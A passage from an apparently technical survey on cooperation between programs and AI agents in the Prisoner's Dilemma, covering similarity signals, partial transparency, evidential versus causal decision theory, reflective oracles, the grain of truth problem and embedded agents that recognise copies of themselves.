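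Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one can't trust the other. Simulation can also harm both, for instance when they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps something private.

### Cooperating with similar programs

Most agents can learn something about each other without being able to read each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduce this information to a single number, which tells each program roughly how different the other one is. (Agents that are similar but get no such signal raise a separate problem.)

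In their example, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than this threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 0.75 to defect more often. The difference is now 0.25, so this player's program cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The other program cooperates if the noise is at most 0.75. With the payoffs Oesterheld and colleagues use, where the top reward is 4, the player who lowered the threshold earns 2.75 on average instead of 3. The player can't defect more without also looking different, which makes the other program defect more often too. The player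 loses more from that than they gain from their own extra defection.

With a top reward of 5, the same change earns 3.125, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. As with the ε-grounded bot, this is because occasional defection earns more when the other player usually cooperates. Equal thresholds of up to two thirds still give an equilibrium. At two thirds, each program cooperates two thirds of the time and each player earns about 2.56, much more than 1.

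A similarity signal can support all the outcomes that full access to code can, if one is free to choose how to measure similarity. But supporting all of them requires measures that have little to do with similarity, such as one that returns 0 for a particular pair of programs and 1 for every other pair. Oesterheld and colleagues show that more natural measures favour fair outcomes in games like the one with a top reward of 4, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to both players' payoffs. Their result requires, among other conditions, that no program looks more similar to a given program than its own copy does. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for both players gives them equal payoffs.

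They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the two actions with complicated mathematical functions, and a network cooperates to the extent that its output resembles one function rather than the other. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. They trained two networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other.

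Players that started as random networks ended up near mutual defection in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same, so neither learned to. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to play well against both its own copy and random networks. The networks then tended to cooperate when the difference was low and defect when it was high. In 26 of these runs, they went from almost full cooperation to partial cooperation after training against each other. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77.

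### From code to beliefs

A similarity score depends on both programs. Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general way to describe partial information, in which each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its code. A transparency map τ produces this belief. It takes the program π that a player submits and returns τ(π), a probability distribution over the programs that the player might have submitted.

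At one extreme, τ(π) gives probability 1 to π. The other program can then identify exactly which program it faces, as in Tennenholtz's game. At the other extreme, τ(π) is the same for every π. The programs get no information about each other, so choosing a program is no different from choosing an action.

Between these extremes, Duclaux and colleagues use maps in which the probability assigned to a program π′ falls with its distance d from the true one:

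τ(π)(π′) ∝ exp(−d(π, π′)/T).

This formula is a softmax with temperature T. It describes how well the observer can tell the counterpart's code apart from similar code, not errors in anyone's choices. The counterpart may follow its code exactly.

DupocBot needs a slight change to use such a belief. For each program the belief allows, it searches for a proof that the program would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the programs for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α, a threshold that represents its caution.

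Suppose there are three possible programs: the true one, another at distance 1 and a third at distance 3. DupocBot can prove that the first two would cooperate, but not that the third would. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The first two total 96%, so a DupocBot with α = 0.8 cooperates. At T = 5, the probabilities are 42%, 35% and 23%. The first two now total 77%, so it defects against the same counterpart. This version of DupocBot can also lose to a defector, because the true program might only look like a cooperator.

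Information about another player's program supports cooperation only if it limits what that program can do in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action they like. For example, suppose players can test each other's programs on a fixed list of inputs. If the real game always uses an input that isn't on the list, a program can pass every test and still defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

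### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much information programs need about each other to cooperate. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The other four simulate their counterpart in various ways. For example, TitForTatBot does what its counterpart would do against a program that always cooperates. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. These are the payoffs from the game with a top reward of 4, each reduced by 1, so the incentives are the same.

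With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. The players always cooperate with each other in the first group, do so in 11 out of 18 games on average in the second, and never do so in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot at least one time in nine. To see which equilibrium a population might reach, the researchers simulated programs that meet at random and become more common if they earn more than average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

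They then varied the caution α and the transparency, which they defined as the share of the uncertainty about a counterpart's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a signal with a transparency of 0.5 removes 1.5 bits on average. One kind of signal was based on behaviour, and the distance between two programs was the number of counterparts they treat differently. The other was based on code, and the distance was the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

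| Caution (α) | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With α = 0.8 and a signal based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled between programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

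Programs therefore need each other's full code to cooperate only if they require certainty. More cautious programs need more information, and which kind of signal works better depends on how cautious they are.

The exact thresholds apply only to this set of eight programs. They also rest on an assumption about DupocBot's games against two of the simulating programs, because the outcome of those games depends on the open question about proof lengths. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proofs DupocBot needs are too long for it to find. When they assumed the opposite, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, full cooperation could appear at a low level of transparency, disappear as transparency increased and then return.

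## Agents that predict others built like themselves

An agent that can't read its counterpart's code and gets no signal of how similar the two are still knows something about its own reasoning. If the counterpart reasons in the same way, the agent can predict the counterpart's action by working out what it would do in the same position.

How well an agent can predict a counterpart from its own decision depends on how the counterpart chooses. If the counterpart tosses a coin, the agent's decision is no evidence of how the coin lands. If the counterpart is an exact copy with no randomness and the same input, it will make the same decision as the agent. Most cases lie in between. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give two reasons to expect some similarity. Agents may have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or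 animals that share genes, or they may have found similar solutions to similar problems.

### The probability of a match

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Suppose an agent believes that, whichever action it takes, its counterpart will take the same one with probability p. If it cooperates, it expects 3p. If it defects, it expects

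p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, so p must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and it is 3/4 with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use.

The words "whichever action it takes" matter because an observer who estimates p by counting matches could mistake two similar habits for a connection between the choices. Two players who each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, will match in 82% of rounds, which is above the threshold. But the counterpart cooperates 90% of the time whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6. The agent needs two separate probabilities: a, that the counterpart cooperates if the agent does, and b, that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is better when 3a > 1 + 4b, which is impossible if a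 and b are equal.

### Evidence and influence

This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Under causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, the agent should defect even if p is 1. The agent's choice is evidence about its counterpart's choice but can't influence it, and defecting gives the agent a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does.

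Defenders of the evidential view reply that when two exact copies play, one can't defect while the other cooperates, so the causal argument relies on comparisons with outcomes that never occur. Two copies that reason causally both defect and earn 1 each, while two that reason evidentially both cooperate and earn 3 each. A causal theorist can accept all this and still maintain that each cooperator would have earned more by defecting if the other's choice had stayed the same. Both sides agree that an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, but they disagree about whether that evidence is a reason to cooperate.

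To predict the players, an observer needs to know whether they reason causally or evidentially, but not which way is right. Two copies of a causal reasoner make the same choice as reliably as two copies of an evidential reasoner, but the causal reasoners both defect. An evidential reasoner that knows its counterpart reasons causally should expect it to defect regardless of its own choice, however similar the two are in other ways.

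### Where the estimate comes from

With an exact copy, p is 1, so the agent doesn't need to estimate it. With a counterpart that is only similar, the agent has to predict what the counterpart would do if the agent cooperated and what it would do if the agent defected. The agent can test only the prediction for the action it actually takes.

Suppose an agent and its counterpart have defected against each other a hundred times. The agent knows that defecting earns 1, but it has no record of what happens when it cooperates. Cooperating is worth trying if the probability that the counterpart would also cooperate is above 1/3. One agent might put that probability at 60% and another at 20%, because they have learned different rules of thumb for judging when two programs behave alike. The record fits both estimates equally well. The first agent cooperates and finds out whether its estimate was right,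 while the second keeps defecting and never finds out what would happen if it cooperated.

Someone can run a program to help resolve a disagreement about what it does. It is harder to resolve a disagreement about what a deterministic program would have done if a similar program had chosen differently. If both programs are fixed, that different choice is mathematically impossible, so no run will show it. Two agents can therefore agree on everything they can check and still assign different values to p.

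An agent could occasionally cooperate at random to gather data, but random defections could disrupt cooperation that already works. Two agents could talk, but each would have to judge whether the other's promise makes cooperation likely, using the same rules of thumb that caused their estimates to disagree. Training or competition may favour agents whose estimates agree, since they earn more together, but nobody knows how strong this pressure is.

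### The grain of truth problem

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn about each other from their actions. Suppose each player assigns prior probabilities to the strategies the other might use and updates them by Bayes' rule. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they know the game, always choose the best reply given their beliefs, and each give some positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the other's actual strategy.

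The condition is hard to satisfy. Each player's actual strategy is the best reply to its own beliefs, so each list must contain the strategies that result from reasoning about the other list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which this works. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all but one of the strategies on the list cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The remaining strategy never defects first. The best reply to any mixture of these is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect for ever. That strategy is also on the list, so the players learn to predict each other. They either cooperate for ever or eventually both defect for ever.

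If we add tit for tat to the list, the best reply is no longer on it. For example, a player can now do better by cooperating again after a defection to see whether the other player will do the same, and neither player's list includes this kind of experiment.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. Suppose Ann's best reply isn't on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his best reply may change to one that isn't on Ann's list. If Ann adds that, her best reply may change too. A solution needs lists that already contain every best reply to the strategies on them.

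More computing power doesn't help either. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, plans perfectly and considers every environment in a very broad class based on computer programs. But AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything in that class, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. In such a world its model is misspecified, and its predictions are not guaranteed to become accurate.

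### Oracles that can answer at random

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program might not be able to answer itself. A reflective oracle works as follows:

1. The question names a program and a threshold q, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than q. The program may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle.
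2. If the probability is greater than q, the oracle answers yes. If it is less, the oracle answers no.
3. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random. It has similar freedom when the program might run for ever without producing an output.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a contrary program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always gives the same answer, it is wrong, because the program outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random in that case.

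The threshold determines the odds of the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the contrary program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. Unless 1 − r equals the threshold, the second rule requires a definite answer, which the program then contradicts. If the threshold were 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30% of the time.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions whose values, V₁ and V₂, lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. When one action is better, the agent always takes it. The oracle can answer at random only when the actions are equally good, so the randomness never lowers the value of the agent's choice.

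Matching pennies shows how this works with two agents. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if they match, and Bob wins if they don't. If Bob shows heads with probability b, Ann wins with probability b by showing heads and 1 − b by showing tails, so she has to predict whether b is greater than 1/2. Bob has to predict whether Ann shows heads less than half the time. If Ann always showed heads, Bob would always show tails, and Ann would then do better with tails. Their predictions and choices are consistent only if both show heads half the time.

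Ann and Bob each know exactly how the other decides, but neither can predict the other's choice better than a coin toss would. A softmax model would also predict an even split, whatever the value of β, because both actions are worth the same. This randomness isn't error, and it depends on the payoffs in a way that an error rate would not show. If matching on heads were worth twice as much to Ann as matching on tails, Bob would show heads only a third of the time, while Ann would still show them half the time.

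With a reflective oracle, Leike and colleagues can define a list of strategies that contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies to a wide range of beliefs about the list. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but they describe a procedure that approximates it by guessing the answers to more and more questions with increasing precision, running the programs for longer each time, and revising guesses that turn out to be inconsistent. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they are close enough. The result shows that agents can model each other consistently, but doesn't provide a practical way to build them.

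### What the players learn

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time but would win every time if it always played heads. The second could also win every time, by playing the opposite of the first agent's next move. But each starts out almost certain that departing from its routine will leave it with no reward for the rest of the game. Each wins often enough that the risk doesn't seem worth taking, so neither learns that its belief is false. Like the agent that never tries cooperating, they are held back by a belief about actions they don't take.

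Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, then later draws again, instead of averaging over all its hypotheses. The draws make it try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this in any computable environment, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1. The agents may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise.

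Leike and colleagues also stated that ordinary Bayesian agents with their list would converge in a known repeated game, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier paper did not state or prove this part entirely correctly. They supply the missing proof and extend the oracles to agents with more than two actions. In their version, players can converge to equilibria in which they choose at random, although a Bayesian player has no need to randomise. They also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and uses them instead of long-range planning.

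### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects what happens on the screen but isn't part of the game. Such an agent changes its beliefs about the world only in response to what it observes, so it can't learn anything about similar agents from its own choices.

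The most direct alternative is to predict actions and observations together, as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a trivial world where each observation just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will be a repeat. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen by an adversary, so the agent might never produce one. The cause is again a missing grain of truth, because the agent's own behaviour isn't among its hypotheses. They consider reflective oracles an excellent solution, but point out that agents with them have unlimited computing power.

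Meulemans and colleagues develop a theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the world. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything around it behave. It updates these beliefs after each observation and each of its own actions. Its beliefs therefore contain a self-model, which predicts what it will do, along with predictions about everyone else.

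For a simple case, suppose an agent thinks it lives in one of two equally likely universes. In one, it and its counterpart each cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other they each cooperate 10% of the time. Within each universe the two choices are independent. But if the agent cooperates, it is probably in the first universe, so the probability that its counterpart cooperates too is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

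If it defects, the probability is only 0.18. The match probability is therefore 0.82, which is above 5/7, and evidential reasoning favours cooperation. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its counterpart would put the probability at 0.5 whatever it did. So the agent's choice is evidence about the counterpart only because the agent is unsure what kind of agent it is. If it knew that both of them cooperate 90% of the time, its own choice would tell it nothing new. (An agent that responds to this calculation by always cooperating fits neither universe, which is why a grain of truth is so important to the theory.)

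Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the prior probability of a universe with what it would be if the agent and its surroundings were independent. If w(λ) is the prior probability of a universe that combines a policy π with surroundings ν, the degree of similarity is

log( w(λ) / (w(π)w(ν)) ).

In the example, each universe has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the degree of similarity is 1 bit. If the degree of similarity is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that does not include itself in its model of the world.

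These agents choose actions evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues could have made them causal by letting them update their beliefs only on what they observe, not on what they do. The researchers prefer the evidential version partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current AI models that predict sequences also estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions.

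### Recognising a copy

The main example of cooperation is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. The agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation or fear retaliation. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same list of deterministic policies.

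At first both agents defect. Each round in which they do the same thing is evidence that they are copies, because independent policies would probably have differed by now. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the list would have defected in every round so far, provided the other player did too. A pair of copies produces the record with probability m and an independent pair with probability m², so Bayes' rule gives

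P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better once this probability exceeds 1/2. Suppose α is 0.1 and m halves in each of the first few rounds.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 64% | Cooperate |

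Both agents cooperate in every round from the fifth onward. They don't need to see each other's code or receive a similarity signal. A causal agent with the same beliefs would defect in every round, even when almost certain that it was facing a copy.

Whether the agents cooperate depends on α. Some policies on the list always defect, so m can't fall to zero. If m levels off at 0.2, the agents need an α above 1/6 to start cooperating, and with an α of 0.1 they would defect forever. Both outcomes are consistent with correct updating from the same record.

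The copies also have to be free of noise. Every policy on the list is deterministic, so a single round in which the agents act differently would rule out that they are copies. If one agent meant to cooperate but defected by accident, both would defect from then on. A list that allowed for random errors could avoid this, but each matching move would then be weaker evidence that the agents are copies.

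### What the proofs establish

Meulemans and colleagues support their claims about cooperation with proofs and worked examples, not with simulated agents. Their general theorem covers repeated games in which the players know the payoffs and see each other's actions. It requires a grain of truth, now including the agent's own behaviour, and beliefs that never give any possible action zero probability. Under these conditions, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and its predictions of what will actually happen are nearly correct.

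The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection can be an equilibrium of this kind, for example when α is too small. If the agents' prior beliefs treat their policies as independent, they end up close to an ordinary Nash equilibrium instead.

Meulemans and colleagues show that some agents can meet the conditions by proving that a suitable predictor exists, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor. It considers every computable universe and can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and they argue that this makes similarity between agents likely. Describing one agent and adding "twice" takes about half as much text as describing two different agents. This is a good reason to consider a pair of copies more likely than any particular pair of different agents. But there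 are many more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same, so the argument doesn't establish that α is large enough for cooperation.

An agent can correctly predict everything that happens and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the counterpart is a program that defects four times and then cooperates whatever anyone does, rather than a copy of the agent. The agent in the table would come to believe that it had met its copy and would cooperate forever, earning 2 per round when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Nothing it observed would contradict its belief, because it would never test that belief by defecting.

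Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same probabilities to judge what would happen if they acted differently. These probabilities come from outside the game and reflect what is known about how the agents are related, for example that a designer trained them by having them play against themselves. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once is such an equilibrium if the probabilities treat the players as copies.
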